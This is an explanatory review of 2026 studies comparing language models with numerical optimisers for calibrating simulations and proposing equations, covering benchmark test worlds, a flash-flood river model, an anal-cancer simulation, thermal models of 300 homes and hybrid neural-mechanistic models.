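The agents that modelled motors and drive trains wrote optimisation scripts and let a numerical method search for the parameter values. A language model can also choose the values itself by reading the residuals, changing some of the numbers and running the simulation again, much as an engineer does when calibrating by hand. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same equations and measurements.

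### The same equation with two sets of numbers

Yuh and colleagues take their test worlds from four benchmarks of simulated experiments. ChemBench covers enzyme reactions, BoxingGym covers ecological and statistical processes, ForceBench covers bodies moving under unknown forces, and NewtonBench covers altered versions of physical laws. In each world, a hidden equation produces the measurements. They use the term "model family" for an equation whose parameter values have not been set, so choosing a family means choosing the equation's structure.

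In each of 217 runs, they took 20 measurements under random conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 received ten of them and proposed 11 families, and the researchers added the true one. Four methods then used the same 12 families and all 20 measurements to predict new results. The table gives their squared errors relative to direct prediction, in which the language model predicts each result without using an explicit equation:

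| Method | ChemBench | BoxingGym | ForceBench | NewtonBench | Overall | Right family, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Language model picks the family and sets the numbers | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 79.3 |
| Language model picks the family, numerical method fits it | 0.35 | 1.39 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 79.3 |
| Numerical method fits every family and picks one | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 84.8 |

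Numerical fitting reduced the overall error by 40 per cent without changing any equations. But on BoxingGym it raised the error by 60 per cent. The language model had picked the right family there in only 5 of 27 runs, which may explain the increase. The best-fitting parameters of a wrong equation can predict new results worse than rough but plausible values.

From direct prediction to the last method, the squared error fell by a factor of 4.7, so the predictions were typically about 2.2 times closer to the truth. The last method picks the family with the highest model evidence. For a family $m$ with parameters $\theta$, the evidence is

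$$Z_m = \int \pi_m(\theta)\,L_m(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Here $L_m(\theta)$ is the probability of the measurements for given parameter values. The prior $\pi_m(\theta)$ describes which values are plausible before any measurements. The evidence therefore averages the fit over all plausible values, whereas least squares uses only the best-fitting ones.

This average penalises unnecessary parameters. Suppose an extra parameter could plausibly lie anywhere between 0 and 10, but only values in an interval of width 1 match the data. Averaging over the whole range lowers the evidence about tenfold, so the parameter is worth including only if the matching values make the measurements more than ten times as probable as they are without it.

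Selection by evidence raised the number of correct families from 172 to 184 of 217. The number rose from 5 to 17 of 27 on BoxingGym and from 15 to 25 of 30 on ForceBench, but fell from 63 to 55 of 70 on NewtonBench and from 89 to 87 of 90 on ChemBench. One possible reason for the drops is that the evidence depends on the prior, which the software assigns by general rules. If those rules assign a low probability to the true parameter values, the right equation gets a low score.

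The researchers had put the true family among the candidates, so this test does not measure whether a language model would propose it, as it must in the complete system. After each measurement, the numerical method refits the candidates, and the language model uses the results and residuals to suggest three new families. The software then picks the experiment that should best distinguish the remaining families and parameter values. For example, if two explanations of how a drug slows an enzyme fit equally well, adding a large amount of the substance the enzyme acts on can distinguish them. In tests of an earlier version, choosing experiments this way instead of at random halved the final error on ChemBench and reduced it about 400-fold on ForceBench.

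Even then, accurate predictions did not guarantee an accurate law. In ChemBench, the measured reaction rate is the product of the enzyme's own law and a factor for temperature and acidity. In a separate set of development tests with 63 measurements each, the system's squared error was 87 times smaller than direct prediction's for the measured rate, but only 28 per cent smaller for the enzyme law alone. An error in one factor can cancel an error in the other, as the wrong heat capacity and the wrong heat loss did for the cooling body.

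### Nine language models and a river

Simulated worlds leave out much of what makes calibration hard in practice. In *HydroAgent*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead had nine language models calibrate CREST against measured river flow. CREST is a model that the US National Weather Service uses to forecast flash floods. It divides a river basin into grid cells and calculates how much rain soaks into the soil, evaporates or runs off, and how fast the water reaches the river. The language models changed 11 numbers in CREST, such as how much water the soil can hold, but not its equations.

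The score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which compares the simulated flow $Q^{\text{sim}}_t$ with the measured flow $Q^{\text{obs}}_t$ and its average $\bar{Q}^{\text{obs}}$:

$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \bigl(Q^{\text{obs}}_t - Q^{\text{sim}}_t\bigr)^2}{\sum_t \bigl(Q^{\text{obs}}_t - \bar{Q}^{\text{obs}}\bigr)^2}$$

A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that always gives the average flow scores 0. Each agent had up to 20 rounds of up to ten simulations per river. These are the results for the main test river:

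| Language model | Best score | Rounds used |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.754 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.749 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.729 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.667 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.627 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.613 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.250 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.159 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | −0.189 | 3 |

The human reference is 0.85, so the best agent's typical error was about 28 per cent larger. But the hydrologist who produced the reference also used DREAM, a numerical method that samples many parameter sets and favours those that match the data. Li and colleagues report no run of a numerical method alone with the same 200 simulations, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the expert rather than the numerical method.

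The paper is also inconsistent about its results. The abstract describes the scores above as averages over four rivers, but the results section gives the same numbers for one river. The paper also reports that Opus 4.7 reached the human reference on the largest river, but an appendix shows that every model scored 0.70 or below there. All nine language models now have successors, so their ranking matters less than the mistakes.

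Many agents stopped while their simulations still had obvious room for improvement. Weaker agents repeatedly proposed values outside the permitted ranges. Even the strongest sometimes diagnosed a problem correctly and then changed the wrong parameter. For example, they noticed that the simulated flow fell in the wrong way after a flood but adjusted the flow in the river channel, although the fall depends mainly on the soil and on leakage into the ground.

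### Training on feedback from the simulator

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, in two steps. It first learned to imitate 2,576 excerpts from calibrations by GPT-5. It then practised on ten other rivers, with eight attempts at a time, and the training made the choices in the better attempts more likely. The reward depended mainly on the Nash–Sutcliffe score, with extra credit for repeated improvement. The best scores on the four test rivers were:

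| River basin | Before training | After imitation | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 329 km² (main test river) | 0.65 | −17.53 | 0.68 |
| 2,033 km² | −0.15 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 3,209 km² | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| 40,792 km² | −1.41 | −2.27 | −0.84 |

Training by imitation alone made the model much worse. It learned the form of a good answer but ran only one to four simulations before stopping, compared with 13 to 16 before training. Practice brought the number back to between 12 and 17, and the model then scored better on all four rivers than it had before any training. On the largest river, its predictions were still worse than always predicting the average flow.

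Before any training, this small model scored 0.65 on the main test river, higher than five of the nine much larger models, simply because it kept going. An ordinary optimiser also keeps going until it meets a stopping rule. The final model had worked through 2,880 practice calibrations, so training makes sense only for someone with a great many rivers to calibrate. With four test rivers, it is too early to say how well the training carries over to other climates.

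All these scores measure the fit to the same two months or so of river flow that the agents were trying to match, so they do not show how well the calibrated models would forecast a later flood.

### Sixteen simulations instead of a hundred

A language model did much better in *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues, 2026). The simulation is medical, but the calibration problem is the same as in engineering. It follows HIV-positive men as they develop precancerous lesions, which either heal or turn into anal cancer. The unknown parameters are the yearly probabilities of healing in ten age groups, and the target is the published rate of new cancers at each age.

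The language model, Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters, summarises the simulation's source code before calibration begins. It then proposes ten probabilities and briefly explains its choice. Fixed software checks the proposal, runs the simulation and returns the error for each age group. In one run, the first simulation gave too few cancers at every age, so the language model lowered all ten probabilities from 0.40 to 0.25. This overshot slightly, and later proposals corrected the errors at individual ages.

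Gómez-Guillén and colleagues compared this with two optimisers. One was the Nelder–Mead method, which also fitted the electrolyser's reaction rates. The other was BAxUS, which builds a statistical approximation of the error and uses it to choose the next simulation. In half of the tests, the probability of healing also had to stay level or fall with age. Each method ran ten times in each setting:

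| Method | Simulations, no constraint | Simulations, with constraint | Median squared error, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 16 | 16 | 1.56 × 10⁻⁹ |
| BAxUS | 110 | 110 | 1.33 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Nelder–Mead | 486 | 21,917 | 3.45 × 10⁻⁷ |

Without the constraint, the language model's median error was about 27 times lower than that of BAxUS and nearly a thousand times lower than that of Nelder–Mead.

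This lead looks less impressive in terms of cancer rates. The target rates are around 1 in 1,000. BAxUS missed them by an average of about 1.3 per cent, and the language model by about 0.25 per cent. A meta-analysis is unlikely to determine the rate of a rare cancer to within 1 per cent, so most of the improvement is probably within the uncertainty of the target rates.

In the unconstrained fits, the probability of healing also jumped implausibly up and down between neighbouring age groups, although the simulated cancer rates matched the target closely. The target has only eight age groups, and eight numbers generally can't determine ten unknowns. The constraint removed the jumps. Adding it took one sentence in the prompt, while BAxUS needed nine mathematical functions.

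The comparison gave the language model an advantage, because it received the error for each age group and the meaning of each parameter, while the optimisers received only the total error. A least-squares method could also use the separate errors. It would need 11 simulations to estimate how each of the ten probabilities affects each age group, and could then adjust all ten at once. The study didn't test such a method, so it doesn't show that a language model needs fewer simulations than the best numerical alternative.

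The language model took four to seven times as long as BAxUS because the simulation is fast and the language model is slow. If each simulation run took five minutes, making 94 fewer runs would save almost eight hours, and the language model would probably finish first.

### Thermal models for 300 homes

Experts had written the equations for both the rivers and the cancer model. In *Exploring LLM-Powered Agents for Modeling Thermal Dynamics of Buildings*, Walczak and Bergés (2026) at Amazon instead had a language model write the equations and an optimiser fit the numbers in them. They used a year of thermostat records of indoor temperature, outdoor temperature and heating times from 300 US homes, and kept only the days with heating.

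For each home, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a physical model, such as one with separate temperatures for the air and the walls. An optimiser fits it to the records. The language model then receives the result, notes what worked and writes another physical model. After ten rounds, the software keeps the physical model with the lowest error on days not used for fitting. In five more rounds, the language model designs neural networks to correct that model's remaining error over a whole day.

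The finished models predict the indoor temperature for 24 hours. With physics alone, 90 per cent of the predictions had an error below 3.04 °F (1.7 K). The neural network lowered this threshold to 1.47 °F (0.8 K). Adding expert advice on thermal modelling to the prompt did not help, and the threshold with physics alone was then 3.23 °F.

Walczak and Bergés also ran an established automatic method on the same homes. It starts with the simplest thermal model and adds parts, such as a separate temperature for the heater, as long as each brings a statistically significant improvement. They conclude that the language model matches or exceeds this method, but they show the comparison only as curves and give no error figure for the automatic method. That method had no neural network, and adding the kind used in the hybrid would show how much of the hybrid's accuracy comes from the language model's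 physics.

For some homes, the error varied by several degrees Fahrenheit across five runs with physics alone. Choosing the best of the five on separate validation days made the predictions clearly more accurate. When the language model was allowed to stop once it rated the physical model good enough, it stopped too soon, and a single run gave worse results. However, the best of five such runs was nearly as good as the best of five full-length runs, at about 14 per cent of the cost.

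### How a neural network can cover for wrong physics

Early stopping made the physical models worse but barely affected the hybrids, which combine a physical model with a neural network. The hybrids' error was 1.471 °F when the language model chose when to stop and 1.472 °F when it completed all the rounds. The neural network had compensated for the worse physics, so a hybrid's accuracy is a poor measure of the physics inside it.

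Suppose the physical part of a hybrid model uses a heat loss of 20 watts per kelvin for the cooling body instead of the correct 10. It then predicts that a 200 W heater warms the body by 10 K instead of 20 K. A neural network trained on the difference learns to add 10 K at 200 W, 5 K at 100 W and so on, which makes the hybrid's predictions exactly right.

Now someone insulates the body and halves its heat loss. The engineer halves the parameter, and the physical part predicts 20 K. The network still adds the 10 K it learned for a 200 W heater, so the total prediction is 30 K, but the true rise is 40 K. A network that had learned to double the physical prediction would have given the right answer, but both corrections fit the original data equally well.

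Fitting the physical part first, as in the Amazon study, at least makes it account for as much of the data as it can before the network fits the rest. Its parameters can still be wrong if its equations leave something out, such as sunlight through the windows, which the thermostat records don't include. Walczak and Bergés wanted to check the fitted parameters but could not compare them, because the language model had used different equations in different runs.

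### Hybrids that don't run or don't fit

HDTwinGen, a method from 2024, also has a language model propose hybrid models and revise them after a numerical fit. Guan, Datta and colleagues tested it in *Are LLMs Ready for Neural-integrated Mechanistic Modeling?* (2026) on their NIMM benchmark, which has nine data sets on epidemics, lung cancer and the strength of alloys. On average, 73 per cent of the models HDTwinGen generated ran, compared with 69 per cent when a language model wrote each model in a single attempt.

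Even when the models ran, they often fitted the data badly. When the language model had to write both parts of the hybrid, HDTwinGen's predictions were worse than those of an ordinary neural network on five of the nine data sets. For influenza in the United States, its error was 8.8 when the benchmark supplied the neural network and 164 when the language model wrote it. The extra freedom evidently made a good model much harder to find.

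Guan and colleagues attribute these failures partly to large revisions that break working parts of a model. Their method, NIMMGen, makes one small change at a time and can go back to an earlier version. About 91 per cent of its models ran, and it had the lowest error on every data set.

In these hybrids, the network does not correct the output. It supplies the parameters of the physical model, which can differ from place to place and change over time. This gives wrong physics another way to go unnoticed. In a simple epidemic model, the number of infected people $I$ changes according to

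$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \left(\beta\,\frac{S}{N} - \gamma\right) I$$

where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission, $\gamma$ the rate of recovery and $S/N$ the share of people who can still catch the disease. Suppose this share is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of 0.1 per day. If people stay infectious for five days, $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the network has to supply a $\beta$ of 0.3. If the model wrongly assumes ten days, $\gamma$ is 0.1 and a $\beta$ of 0.2 gives the same curve. Because $\beta$ can change over time, the network can usually match the later course of the epidemic as well.

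The two versions predict different results if people halve their contacts. Infections would shrink by about 5 per cent a day with the correct $\gamma$ but stay level with the wrong one. Guan and colleagues tested one of their COVID-19 models by lowering its transmission rate and found fewer infections, as expected, but both versions here would pass that test. The researchers acknowledge that someone still has to check whether each part of a generated model matches reality.

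### Who chose the equations and who set the numbers

| Case | Who chose the equations | Who set the numbers | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worlds | Language model proposed them, numerical method selected one | Numerical method | Simulated |
| Rivers | Experts | Language model | Measured river flow |
| Cancer model | Experts | Language model | Published cancer rates |
| 300 homes | Language model | Numerical method | Thermostat records |
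| NIMM benchmark | Language model | Numerical method, by training a neural network | Mostly real records |

Only the test worlds allow a direct comparison between language models and numerical methods for setting parameter values, and numerical fitting was better on three of the four benchmarks. The language model did better in the cancer study, but it had information that the optimisers lacked. A numerical method is therefore the better default for a simulation that runs in seconds. It takes little compute, and it doesn't stop after one round because the result looks acceptable.

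The case for using a language model is stronger when each simulation is slow and the effect of each parameter is well known. A language model could also suggest starting values and plausible limits for the parameters, and a numerical method could then finish the fit. Gómez-Guillén and colleagues propose another combination, in which a statistical approximation of the simulation checks each of the language model's suggestions before the real simulation runs.

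None of the studies with real data compared the fitted parameters with independent measurements. An engineer could make this comparison for a few of the 300 homes by heating them at constant power on a cold night and measuring the heat loss directly.
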